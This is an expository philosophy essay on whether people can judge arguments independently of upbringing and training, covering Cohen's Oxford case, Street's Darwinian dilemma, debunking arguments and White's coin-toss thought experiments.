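# Whether one can check an argument independently of influences that shaped one's own standards

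## What it means to judge an argument on its merits

People with firm views on religion, politics or philosophy often hear that they hold them only because of where they grew up or studied. They usually answer that they looked at the arguments and found them good. This answer, the merits reply, faces a problem if the same upbringing or schooling also shaped their idea of what a good argument is. The worry goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the causes which make someone a Churchman in London would have made the same person a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Much of the recent discussion starts from a story that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen told about himself in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first of his 1996 Gifford Lectures.

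### Cohen's case

In 1961 Cohen could choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work in philosophy. He chose Oxford against the advice of some of his teachers in Montreal, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford considered the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths very important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, which anyone who knows the meanings of the words can see is true. Its example of a synthetic sentence is "Ophthalmologists are ill-humored", because one must also know something about the world to see whether it is true.

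In his second year Cohen read "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", in which Harvard's Willard Van Orman Quine denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen hoped Quine was wrong but did not want that hope to settle the matter. So he worked through Quine's arguments, read several replies and at least one discussion more sympathetic to Quine, and decided that the arguments were not good.

Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it. Both groups knew the same arguments. He could not believe that this was an accident, or that the students at each place had reached the local view by reasoning alone. He thought students had found the reasons more persuasive because of the teachers who presented them and their relationships with those teachers. He believed in the distinction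 because he had studied at Oxford, "in some sense of 'because' and in some sense of 'Oxford'". This disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Cohen gave no figures for the split, but *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) has some that are loosely relevant. It reports a survey of the faculty of 99 leading departments in late 2009. Of the 931 philosophers who responded, 64.9% accepted or leaned toward the analytic-synthetic distinction, and 27.1% rejected it or leaned that way. Working in the United Kingdom had a correlation of 0.115 with accepting the distinction, and working in the United States had a correlation of 0.085 with rejecting it. These correlations are weak, and Bourget and Chalmers caution against inferring mechanisms from correlations of that size. A longer list from the same survey, PhilPapers' *Highest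 linear correlations*, includes correlations down to 0.1. It has no entry linking the distinction to the region where a philosopher took a doctorate, which is the closest measure in the data to Cohen's variable.

By 2009, region of training seems to have made little difference when all ages are taken together. But a survey by region and across generations could easily miss a sharp split between two departments in the 1960s. Cohen's worry requires only that he would probably have reached the opposite conclusion had he gone to Harvard, even if the profession as a whole does not divide along these lines.

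### The merits reply

Cohen first defended himself as most people would, by saying that he had judged Quine's arguments on their merits. The reply is natural because the origin of a belief is not a premise in the argument for it. Nobody who defends the analytic/synthetic distinction offers "I went to Oxford" as a step in the argument, so removing that fact leaves the argument just as strong. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, recounts that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded from this that someone whose upbringing inclined them toward the view the evidence supports can count that as luck and carry on.

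AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who think this risk is large and people who think it is small both say they judged the arguments on their merits, regardless of what their friends or employers believe.

Some of the reply's force comes from an ambiguity in the word "because". White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of the belief and a ground for it, whereas going to Oxford is a cause of Cohen's belief but not a ground for it. The philosopher Martijn Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a response to Cohen that shares his lecture's title, accuses Cohen of confusing the two senses. Boot also distinguishes what started a belief from what sustains it now. Oxford may have started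 Cohen's belief, but his assessment of the arguments sustained it, and that assessment could have gone the other way, just as Hume gave up the Presbyterianism he grew up with.

Cohen anticipated much of this. He granted in the Gifford Lectures that the beliefs he had in mind have grounds and have survived reflection, but he was troubled by a comparison. He imagined identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Each then realises that if they had been swapped as babies, they would very likely have swapped religions too. Cohen thought this realisation should make it harder for both to go on as before, even though neither has learned a new argument.

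He turned the thought into an argument with three premises:

- It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
- You lack good reason to prefer it when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than the other side's.
- Many people who hold the beliefs of their upbringing can come to see that better grounds are not what separates them from their rivals, and that upbringing is.

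It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, since hardly anyone regards such beliefs as irrational, but he could not see where it went wrong.

Boot rejects the last premise with a version of the merits reply, arguing that reflective believers keep their belief because they think their grounds are better than the other side's. Boot adds that their position differs from their rivals' because their own belief has survived their reflection, while nobody knows whether the rival belief would have survived it had they grown up with that one. This point has some weight for a person with few rivals to observe. It has less for Cohen, who could see a whole cohort at Harvard that had started from the rival belief, reflected on it with comparable care and kept it. Their example is fairly good evidence that he would have kept it too, had he started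 there.

He also considered the idea that the case for a view is usually deeper where its supporters live. This may well be true, and it would explain how intelligent people come to disagree. But it does not help them decide, because an Oxford graduate who sees the deeper case for the distinction has good reason to think that Harvard graduates see an equally deep case against it.

### What an influence can do

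How far the merits reply succeeds depends on what the influence did. Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her views on gay rights and is irrelevant to whether those views are correct, but it is relevant to somebody else's belief about where she was born. Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, uses a narrower definition that excludes anything bearing on whether the person has evidence for the belief. Under that definition, a teacher who gives a student a good article is not an irrelevant influence, at least with respect to the article.

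A person's standards are whatever they use to get from evidence to belief. They include rules of reasoning and the weights given to different kinds of evidence. Two scientists with the same data may arrive at different theories because one values explanatory power over simplicity and the other does the reverse. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, uses the word more narrowly, for a person's beliefs about which ways of reasoning are proper. Standards also include priors, which are the probabilities someone gives to claims before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Two people can agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still disagree afterwards because their priors differ. If both think the evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the one who started at 20% should end at 50%, and the one who started at 50% should end at 80%.

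An influence can bring an argument to someone's attention, make them misapply standards they already have, or set the standards themselves. An example that the political philosopher Brian Barry put to Cohen helps distinguish these. Two people see the same play. They agree about its good and bad features but disagree about how good it is, because they weigh those features differently. Suppose one of them, Nora, has a mother who is a theatre critic.

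Before a play, Nora's mother tells her that the plot depends on a letter no character had any reason to write. Nora watches for the letter and finds that her mother is right. If her companion then says she dislikes the plot only because of her mother, Nora can fully answer the charge on the merits, because the flaw is in the script and her companion can look for it too. Nora should worry only about selection. If her mother mentions only faults, Nora gets a lopsided list, which she can correct by looking for the play's virtues herself.

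Suppose instead that Nora's mother has a long feud with the playwright, and Nora, out of loyalty, marks this play down for coincidences she forgives in other playwrights' work. She may sincerely say that she judged the play on its merits, but she will be wrong. She can discover this by comparing what she says about this play with what she has said about others, because the inconsistency will look wrong by her own standards.

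If there were no feud, Nora might simply have grown up hearing that plot is what matters in a play and that wit is decoration, and applied this standard evenly to every play she has seen. Her reply that she judged the play on its merits would then be true as far as it goes, since she attended to the play and weighed its features as she always does. Her companion, who grew up among people who loved wit, could say the same just as honestly. Rereading the script would not settle their disagreement, because they agree about what is in it, and checking Nora's judgments of other plays would establish only that she is consistent. She could argue that plot does matter more, but whether she finds that argument convincing will depend in part on the taste she is trying to defend.

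Cohen replied to Barry that whether the two playgoers can comfortably persist in their disagreement depends on how they explain it. They can if each thinks he has the better judgement, but it is peculiar for them to persist if they put the disagreement down to a mere difference of background. Boot reasonably objects that both explanations can be true, since one background may produce better judgement than another. A critic's daughter, for example, may have learned to see plays more clearly. So a standard's origin in upbringing does not by itself count against it. Still, Nora would need some reason to think that her training was better, and her approval of the verdicts it leads her to gives her little reason to think so.

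It is hard to say whether Oxford led Cohen to misapply his standards or shaped the standards themselves. His remark about the persuasiveness of personal presentation suggests misapplication, in which students gave an argument more credit than it deserved because of who was making it. Other details suggest that Oxford shaped the standards. In his first year, he says in the Gifford Lectures, he learned to ask of any large claim whether it was analytic or synthetic, and a speaker who could not answer had lost the exchange. By the time he read Quine's article, he had spent a year practising, and enjoying, a way of testing claims that takes the distinction for granted.

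### When a cause is a reason for doubt

Learning where a belief came from is sometimes only a reason to recheck it. Nora remembers that her mother told her about the letter, checks the script, and ends up as confident as before. Cohen's own example is a person who grew up believing that the earth is round but would have believed it was flat if raised in a different home. This need not trouble anyone, because the grounds for believing the earth is round are overwhelming.

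Other discoveries are reasons for doubt in themselves. First-order evidence bears directly on a claim, while higher-order evidence is about how well one has judged the first-order evidence. Suppose someone believes that the capital of Maine is Portland. An atlas that lists Augusta as the capital is first-order evidence against the belief. Learning that a hypnotist planted the belief is higher-order evidence. Vavova argues that this discovery should shake the belief just as the atlas should, even though it contains no information about Maine. The same goes for learning that one's favourite biology textbook is badly out of date. If only first-order evidence mattered, as Dworkin holds, the victim of hypnosis would be entitled to keep the belief, which Vavova considers absurd.

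Rechecking an argument will not resolve doubts about one's own judgement if the recheck relies on that same judgement. Someone hypnotized into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine will give the same answer again, even after thinking hard about the question.

The merits reply is therefore wrong to treat every fact about origins as beside the point. The opposite mistake is to treat every irrelevant influence as damaging. Nearly all beliefs have some such influence behind them, so this would lead to scepticism about almost everything a person believes. Vavova accordingly distinguishes whether an influence is irrelevant from whether it is damaging. Hypnosis and feuds are clearly damaging, because they make error likely by standards the person already accepts. An upbringing that set those standards is much harder to classify, because the person has to use them, or others from the same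 source, to decide whether it made error likely.

Boot, who aims to defend the beliefs people grow up with, concedes much of this. Upbringing may supply both a belief and the criteria by which people judge it, and may even affect what they see as evidence. Boot calls the result "nurtured reflection" and doubts that anyone can fully escape it. Boot concludes that such a belief can be rational, but that holding it without any doubt is not, especially when many equally capable people who grew up differently reject it. This conclusion is much less demanding of believers than Cohen's argument, but it also means that the merits reply loses most of its appeal, which was that it seemed to make the origin of a belief irrelevant. The philosopher Sharon Street makes a similar point about values. On her account, Darwinian forces have deeply influenced people's values, including those they rely on when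 they reflect.

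## Street's argument that reflection works with contaminated tools

The usual remedy for a suspect influence, such as one's background, is to reflect on the values it shaped and drop any that seem unjustified. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that reflection cannot correct for such influences if realism about value is true. Realists think that some things are good, or worth doing, independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes, which include desires, feelings of approval and judgements about what one has reason to do. For a realist, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone still approved of it after careful thought.

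### The Darwinian dilemma

Street starts with an evolutionary explanation of why people in very different societies judge that their own survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. A creature could judge the opposite in each case, but one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. Street thinks people inherit unreflective feelings that certain actions are called for, not finished moral opinions. On her account, natural selection shaped these feelings, and they in turn shaped the judgements that people later put into words. If humans had evolved as lions did, men might sometimes feel called on to kill other men's offspring, and their considered morality would be different too.

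Street offers this history conditionally, because evolutionary psychology is speculative. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt the evolutionary hypotheses that she and Richard Joyce rely on. Street and Joyce are the best-known evolutionary debunkers, philosophers who argue that moral beliefs, at least as realists understand them, lose their support because of how they evolved. Their argument matters even if the biology is unsettled, since other influences could raise the same problem.

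A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to the independent truths about value. One answer is that selection tracked these truths by favouring ancestors who could grasp what they had reason to do. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that humans might owe their success to responding to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival in which the truth of our ancestors' value judgements plays no part. In the rival explanation, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants.

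Street thinks the rival is clearly better. It is simpler, because it does not require any independent truths about value. It is also less mysterious, because it does not have to explain how perceiving such truths would have helped our ancestors survive. Noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, but a truth about what is worth doing poses no physical danger, so the realist needs some other explanation. The rival also accounts for evolved tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring members of one's own group over outsiders, which would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks that group membership is no reason for better treatment cannot say that this tendency spread because it was correct.

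The realist's other option is to say that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. She thinks such luck is extremely unlikely because there are so many possible sets of values. A realist who takes this option must therefore conclude, in her view, that most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken.

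### From the boat to the tools

An obvious reply is that travellers can steer by a compass, and people have likewise reflected on their values for centuries and changed many of them. Street credits this way of putting the objection to the philosopher Paul Boghossian. She agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but denies that it can play the role of the compass.

Street argues that people can assess an evaluative judgement only by relying on other evaluative judgements. Someone who wonders whether it is right to favour compatriots might ask whether anyone deserves better treatment for being born in a particular place. In asking this, they take for granted that desert matters. They can question that as well, but only by taking something else for granted. When people have adjusted their judgements in this way until they fit together, philosophers say they have reached "reflective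 equilibrium". Street says it is widely agreed that ethics has no method other than this adjustment, which also draws on beliefs about ordinary facts.

Reflection therefore tests some judgements against others from the same stock. If that stock was thoroughly contaminated when reflection began, people have spent centuries assessing mostly mistaken judgements by means of other mostly mistaken judgements. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools, which does not make the materials any purer. Such reflection might make people's values more consistent, but it would not bring them nearer to the truth.

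A real compass works because its needle responds to the earth's magnetic field, which wind and tides do not affect. The realist would need to identify something in reflection that responds to the truth about value and that natural selection did not affect in the same way.

### How much contamination the argument needs

Calling a judgement contaminated describes its history, and the judgement could still be true. Street infers error from contamination by assuming that selection was unrelated to the truth and that there were very many ways to go wrong. She also infers that the values we use as tools for reflection are as contaminated as the rest of our values, because they belong to the same stock. This follows only if the contamination is spread evenly. If 30 of a person's 100 values are correct, the ten they rely on most when reflecting could all be among those 30.

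The overall proportion of errors matters too. If someone settles a yes-or-no moral question by the majority of three of her judgements, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority will be right only about 22% of the time. This simple kind of reflection improves on judgements that are mostly sound and does worse than judgements that are mostly unsound. The gain shrinks if one influence produced all three judgements, because they tend to be wrong together, and it disappears if they always agree. So reflection can make progress with contaminated tools if they are right more often than not and do not all have the same fault.

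In the course handout *Applications in Metaethics*, the philosopher Selim Berker (2013) suggests that realists give Street a "divide and conquer" reply that treats different judgements differently. They can say that selection pushed people away from the truth about some matters, such as whether incest is inherently wrong, and towards the truth about others, such as whether pain should be avoided. They can add that judgements about what makes an act right or wrong are by-products of a general capacity for reasoning.

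Realists often use a third-factor account to explain how selection could push people towards the truth without tracking it. For example, helping one's children keeps them alive, which explains why the judgement that one should help them became widespread. The realist says that it also explains why the judgement is true. Street objects that the realist has assumed that keeping children alive is good, which is one of the judgements in question, and then observed that selection favoured it. This objection is fair if the aim is to reassure somebody who doubts all of their values, but it does not show that the realist's account is false. If the account is true, reflection may well have brought people closer to the truth, even though they cannot demonstrate this without relying on some of their values.

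It is also hard to sort the contaminated values from the clean ones. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer attribute the difference to an evolved aversion to close-range violence, and conclude that people should trust only their utilitarian intuitions. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), draws on Guy Kahane's work to reply that people reach impartial concern for everyone by reasoning from their concern for a few, which selection may also have shaped. If reasoning passes on the faults of its starting points, as Street says, the utilitarian intuitions are also suspect. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), argues that using evolution to debunk only some moral views is incompatible with Street's more sweeping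 argument.

Facts that have nothing to do with value can help expose errors. Vavova cites a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan of otherwise identical CVs with different names. Candidates with stereotypically white names did much better than those with stereotypically black names. A recruiter who learns this has good reason to distrust their own rankings and needs no theory of evolution to see why. But the finding reveals an error only because the recruiter already believes that a candidate's name and race don't affect who is best for the job. Someone who considered race a proper criterion would learn only that recruiters had applied it.

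Facts can also undermine a value judgement that rests on a factual mistake, as when someone who saw no harm in boiling lobsters learns that lobsters feel pain. In both cases the correction relies on a value that the facts did not test. Street's argument therefore still applies to people's most basic values, although it does not rule out correcting many of the judgements that depend on them.

This limits what the argument implies about upbringing and education. Oxford may have taught Cohen to value the analytic/synthetic distinction, but he arrived with standards he had acquired in Montreal, many of which he shared with philosophers at Harvard. He could use those standards to examine what Oxford had taught him. Street's argument requires an influence that reached nearly all of a person's standards in the relevant area. Natural selection might be such an influence on values, but a graduate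 school seldom is.

### Whether the argument spreads to factual reasoning

Street denies that the same argument threatens science, although people also test their factual beliefs against other factual beliefs. She says people's initial factual beliefs need not have been mostly mistaken, because the best explanation of how people came to have them is that evolution favored creatures whose beliefs tracked the facts. Any explanation of why it was useful to form beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs has to mention that these things harmed creatures who failed to notice them.

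Street's reply works best for things that could have injured or fed our ancestors. She notes that most organisms would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves. Abstract questions, such as whether there are analytic truths, are at least as remote from survival. To answer them, people have to extend methods that worked on more familiar objects, and natural selection gives us little reason to think the extended methods are reliable.

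The methods themselves raise a further problem. In 2006 Street argued only about reasons for action, but she thought her argument could be extended to reasons for belief, and she argued for this in a 2009 article. Vavova illustrates the extension with tigers. If every tiger people have met ate meat, they take this as a reason to think the next one will. Street argues that selection favoured this habit because it led to true beliefs about tigers, not because anyone had perceived an independent truth about what counts as a reason for belief.

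If Street is right about this, the realist's claim that some facts about good reasoning do not depend on anyone's attitudes loses support, but the habit remains a good way to form beliefs about tigers. The extension therefore damages factual standards less than the original argument damages values. A bad method of predicting what tigers eat will sooner or later produce a false prediction, but people with bad basic values may never recognise any result of those values as a failure.

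Berker doubts that factual beliefs are much better off than beliefs about values, since the evolutionary explanation of why people can trust their eyes relies on evidence that people gathered with their eyes. He imagines a book of unknown origin about an undocumented period of history. According to a passage halfway through, people carefully screened books of this sort for accuracy and destroyed the unreliable ones. The passage gives no reason to trust the book. Berker concludes that doubts about values are one case of the general problem of showing that our most basic faculties are reliable without using them. Street accepts that the explanation of eyesight is circular, but she thinks it still gives people some reason for confidence because it explains how accurate sight would have helped. The comparison with the book shows that this explanation could not persuade somebody who doubted all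 their senses at once, but it is still useful to people who already trust their senses to some extent and want to know how far they should.

Vavova argues that the extension to reasons for belief defeats itself, because a debunker who tells people to distrust all their beliefs about reasons for belief is offering them a reason for belief, which they would also have to distrust. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, answers with the case of Eric, who reaches conclusions about some difficult moral questions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his thinking about what is right and what it is rational to believe. Eric infers that he should give up his new conclusions, although he cannot fully trust that inference either. Koon says that he should still suspend judgement. This seems correct, because Eric's doubts about his ability to respond to the news do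 not make the opinions he formed under the drug any more credible. Koon adds that researchers know very little about how norms of reasoning evolved, so for now the extension has much weaker empirical support than the argument about morality.

### Giving up independent value

Street accepts the evolutionary story but finds it far-fetched that most evaluative judgements are mistaken, so she rejects realism rather than adopting scepticism. On her view, truths about value depend on evaluative attitudes. One version of this view holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has this reason would survive in her reflective equilibrium. The result of testing values against one another then settles what is true, so the test is no longer a faulty way of finding out about something beyond those values. People can still be mistaken, for example in thinking that outsiders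 deserve worse treatment, if that judgement would not survive scrutiny in light of their other values.

One objection to this view is that it appears to imply that a perfectly consistent Caligula, whose values all supported torturing people for fun, would have conclusive reason to do it. According to Berker, Street has devoted an article to arguing that this is less counterintuitive than it seems. Berker also thinks that Street's own theory is vulnerable to her argument, because the case for it relies on intuitions about value with the same evolutionary origin. Street answers that an alien with completely different values could arrive at the same theory from the same considerations. Berker responds that this would not hold for an alien whose deepest conviction was that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone.

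Whatever its merits in ethics, Street's solution does not help with ordinary factual questions. The shape of the earth does not depend on what anybody would believe after reflection. Someone who worries about where their standards for judging factual questions came from cannot remove the worry by making the truth depend on those standards.

### Vavova's dilemma for the debunker

Vavova defends realists by asking whether people may use any of their moral beliefs when they respond to the debunker. If they may, they can argue that selection led them to some moral truths, because pain is bad, survival is good, and selection inclined people to believe both. They can then use these truths to correct their other moral beliefs. In her 2014 paper, Vavova concludes that people who may reason in this way have no good reason to think they are mistaken. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* (2021),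 she concedes that they may have some reason to worry, but maintains they can correct themselves.

If people may not use any of their moral beliefs, they cannot tell whether evolution led them astray. The debunker has to assume that true moral beliefs differ from those that helped our ancestors reproduce. People find this plausible because of their moral beliefs, such as that racial discrimination is wrong even if suspicion of people who looked different was once advantageous. If they set all such beliefs aside, they would have no idea how far the true beliefs and the advantageous ones overlap. Vavova compares them to someone who has to estimate whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing without knowing anything about what is in either.

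Vavova does not claim to have shown that anyone's moral beliefs are true. She distinguishes the debunker, who offers scientific evidence of error, from the traditional sceptic, who demands that people prove their beliefs reliable without assuming any of them. Nobody can meet the sceptic's demand even for eyesight, so she thinks it raises no special problem for morality and has nothing to do with evolution. She recognises that using moral beliefs to answer the debunker looks suspicious. A patient whose optometrist suspects colour blindness cannot rule it out by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue. She leaves open whether moral beliefs are permissible evidence, because she thinks the debunker fails either way.

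Koon has the best reply. He denies that people need to know something about a subject to discover that they are bad judges of it. In one of his examples, Marcus has beliefs about "morphic resonance fields". He then learns that these beliefs all came from a microchip that neuroscientists implanted in his brain to swindle him out of his inheritance. Marcus should give up the beliefs and regard himself as an unreliable judge of such fields, even though this leaves him with no idea what they are like.

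Vavova responds to a similar example, in which someone who knows nothing about American history draws a name from a hat to find out who the 19th president was. In her view, they should expect to be wrong because they already know that the draw has no connection with the facts about presidents. She would presumably say that Marcus likewise assumes that the truth about the fields has no connection with what the swindlers wanted him to believe. Koon answers this kind of objection by saying that Marcus needs only to suspend judgement, which means giving the possibility of a convenient connection no more weight than many other possibilities.

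If Marcus divides his confidence equally among many possibilities, the chance that the chip gave him true beliefs will be small. Vavova regards rules for dividing confidence this way as controversial, and points out that they would threaten any belief with many coherent alternatives, whatever its origin. But Marcus does not need to calculate his chances, because the chip was the only source of his beliefs, and once he knows what it was for, he has nothing left to support them. If people may keep their beliefs until they get evidence of error, learning about the chip has to count as such evidence, and Marcus can recognise it without knowing anything about the fields. This is a serious problem for Vavova's claim that evidence of error always requires some knowledge of the subject.

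It is less clear that evolution resembles the chip. Koon argues that natural selection gave people moral instincts to make them cooperate, and that chance helped determine which ones. He cites the primatologist Richard Wrangham's explanation of why chimpanzees are so much more violent than bonobos, although the two species share 99.6% of their genes. Chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food north of the Congo River, while bonobos lived south of it, where there were no gorillas. Koon suggests that if a few thousand gorillas could make that much difference, human moral instincts could easily have been very different too.

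Marcus, however, had no support for his beliefs apart from the chip. Many moral beliefs have survived centuries of argument, so the comparison holds only if that argument added no support. Street's claim that we reflect with contaminated tools would show this only if the contamination was nearly complete. Koon's point about chance also assumes that people should doubt a belief when they learn that they could easily have ended up with a different one. White has examined this assumption through thought experiments about chance and reasoning.

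## White's thought experiments about chance and reasoning

Ronald Dworkin, who defended the merits reply in 1996, thought that people need not doubt a moral belief just because they could easily have ended up with a different one. He believed that only moral reasons count for or against a moral belief, and that facts about its origin are not moral reasons. White's cases help to test this view.

### Dworkin's lucky taxpayer

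Dworkin imagined a rich person who thinks justice requires higher taxes to help the poor, and who takes some pride in a view that will cost her money. Scientists then prove that all moral convictions come from self-interest, often unconscious. She must accept that a hidden selfish motive gave her this opinion, and that she would have held a different one if it had suited her better. Dworkin said she still has no reason to change her mind, because her opinion was about justice and she never offered her own unselfishness as an argument for it. She can consider it lucky that self-interest led her to the right answer.

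She would need a moral premise to get from psychology to a conclusion about justice. If she agreed with Kant that actions have moral worth only when reason motivates them, she might conclude that nobody ever does anything of moral worth. If she favoured the taxes because they would make people happier, the discovery would give her no reason to reconsider, since the taxes would still have the same effects.

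Dworkin limited this defence to beliefs about morality, aesthetics, mathematics and philosophy, which would include Cohen's belief in analytic truths. He thought it fair to ask whether a belief about the physical world was caused by the things it concerns, because those things can affect the nervous system. But nobody can imagine a world exactly like ours except that slavery is morally just, so nobody can test whether people there would still think it wrong.

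Dworkin also thought people should weigh any sceptical argument against the convictions they would have to give up to accept it. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism*, which notes that Street wrote a reply to him, describes his position as a holistic choice between objective morality and having to countenance genocide. This is a strong defence of the belief that genocide is wrong, because hardly anyone is more certain of a theory about where beliefs come from than of that belief. It is a much weaker defence of a view about tax rates or analytic truths.

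The proof about self-interest, like the news about the hypnotist, gives the taxpayer reason to doubt her own judgement. Dworkin came close to admitting this when he wrote that people can be more confident in an opinion when they can explain why those who reject it went wrong, and should be more modest when they cannot. If he is right, facts about where opinions come from affect how confident people should be.

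### Undermining and blocking

White distinguishes two ways in which a belief's cause might count against it. In undermining debunking, a person is justified in a belief until they learn what caused it. In blocking debunking, the cause prevents the person from ever being justified, whether or not they learn about it.

The course handout *Epistemology of debunking* (2026) illustrates the difference with a murder. Someone hears that Jones is dead and that Smith had vowed the day before to kill him, and reasonably concludes that Smith did it. Learning that Smith was in another city undermines this belief. If the person instead learns that they have just spent two years in a coma, and that the coma caused their beliefs about Smith and Jones, they learn that they never had any reason to suspect Smith. Discovering that whoever reported Smith's vow had made it up would be a better example of undermining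 than the alibi, which is evidence about Smith and not about the cause of the belief.

Cohen's case looks more like undermining than blocking, because his belief seemed well supported until he noticed how opinion divided between the two schools. One explanation of his unease is that he would have accepted the distinction even if there were no analytic truths, since Oxford would have taught it anyway. Such insensitivity to the truth cannot block justification. If it did, no false belief could be justified, since anyone who holds a false belief believes it even though it is false. But a detective can be justified in believing that Smith is guilty even if somebody has skilfully framed him.

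The handout also sets out White's objection to the suggestion that learning that a belief is insensitive undermines it. Suppose the detective believes that Smith is guilty and that nobody has framed him. If conspirators had framed him, they would have produced the same evidence and she would still believe that they had not, so her belief is insensitive. If realising this removes her justification for ruling out a conspiracy, she is not justified in thinking Smith guilty either. The same reasoning applies to almost any belief based on evidence, so it leads to general scepticism.

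### Moving the coin

The problem may instead be chance. In Coin in the Head, White imagines that a coin toss inside a person's head settles what they believe. Suppose that when Cohen considered Quine's arguments, heads would make him reject them and tails would make him accept them, and that either way he would feel he was following the reasons. If he learns this, he should return to the confidence he had before the toss, because the coin was equally likely to land heads whether Quine was right or wrong.

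If a coin toss chooses a student's university instead of directly determining his opinion, his opinion may still depend on the toss, but the toss doesn't replace his thinking. At Oxford he reads Quine, compares the replies and makes up his mind, and the toss doesn't affect how well he does this. Chance often puts people in a good position to learn. Someone who tosses a coin between a chemistry course and an alchemy course, and ends up in chemistry, need not doubt the periodic table, even if the alchemists would have talked her out of it. So the fact that someone could easily have believed otherwise is not enough to make their belief doubtful.

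The student, however, has good reason to think that chemists understand matter better than alchemists do. Vavova describes a version of Cohen's case in which he has no comparable reason. Oxford and Harvard each hire one of two excellent chefs, one of whom sprinkles antidepressants on the food to cheer up the academics. The drugs also cause false beliefs that facts cannot change. Cohen does not know which chef went where, so there is an even chance that he has been doing philosophy on drugs, and he should lose confidence much as he would in Coin in the Head.

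Cohen therefore needs to be able to tell that chance put him at a reliable school. Suppose one school reliably leads students to the truth about the distinction and the other reliably leads them away from it. Studying at Oxford is then either an excellent or a terrible way to form an opinion, while studying wherever the coin sends you gives the right answer half the time. Both descriptions fit what Cohen did. Like Nora, he needs a reason to trust his training other than that he agrees with the conclusions it led him to.

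### Lucky Moore and Lucky Russell

The philosopher G. E. Moore held up his hands to prove that there is a world outside the mind. White's case Lucky Moore is about perception. In a simple version, someone tosses a fair coin while Moore is asleep and, if it lands tails, removes his hands and gives him a perfect illusion of still having them. If it lands heads, they leave him alone. The coin lands heads, and Moore wakes up, learns about the arrangement and looks at his hands.

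Moore's eyesight is working perfectly, but he should be only 50% confident that he has hands. His experience would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, so it does not favour heads over tails. In a similar case from Vavova, a friend confesses to having tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and simulate the conversation. You would have learned nothing new if the friend had merely remarked that you might be a brain in a vat, but the confession makes it as likely as not that you are one.

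In Lucky Russell, a case about reasoning, the coin decides whether Bertrand Russell receives a drug that makes bad arguments feel compelling. It lands heads, so he gets no drug, and he works through a valid argument from premises he knows to be true. If it had landed tails, he would have felt just as sure of a conclusion that did not follow. If Russell's evidence is that his argument seems valid to him, he is in the same position as Moore.

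White thinks the cases differ because Russell's evidence is his premises, not how things seem to him. Moore could have the same experience without having hands, but if Russell's premises are true, his conclusion must be true. The probability of the conclusion given the premises is therefore 100%, and adding that Russell took the drug does not lower it. This also fits how people normally argue, since a mathematician who proves a theorem cites axioms and earlier results, not a feeling that each step was correct.

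Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, explains why probability theory handles doubts about perception more easily than doubts about reasoning. People can treat their senses as instruments. Someone who is 50% confident that a wall is red becomes more confident when it looks red to her. If she then learns that her colour vision does no better than chance, she should return to 50%, or to 80% if she had started there.

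In Schoenfield's example about reasoning, a cargo pilot is 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She correctly works out from her gauges that she has enough. Ground control then tells her she has been short of oxygen, which makes pilots no better than chance at interpreting such readings. It seems she should go back to 50%. But before take-off she would have said that the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel a plane with those readings is likely to have.

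Schoenfield tries treating the pilot's reasoning as another instrument, one that indicates whether the gauges support her having enough fuel. For the warning to send her back to 50%, she must have been undecided beforehand about what the gauges support. But if that was rational, it was also rational for her to be only 50% confident about the fuel on seeing the gauges. In that case the gauges alone supported neither answer, and the instrument was wrong whichever answer it gave. Schoenfield suggests a different explanation of why people give up beliefs in such cases. They normally treat the conclusions they reach on reflection as more expert than their snap opinions, and the warning gives the pilot reason to stop doing so.

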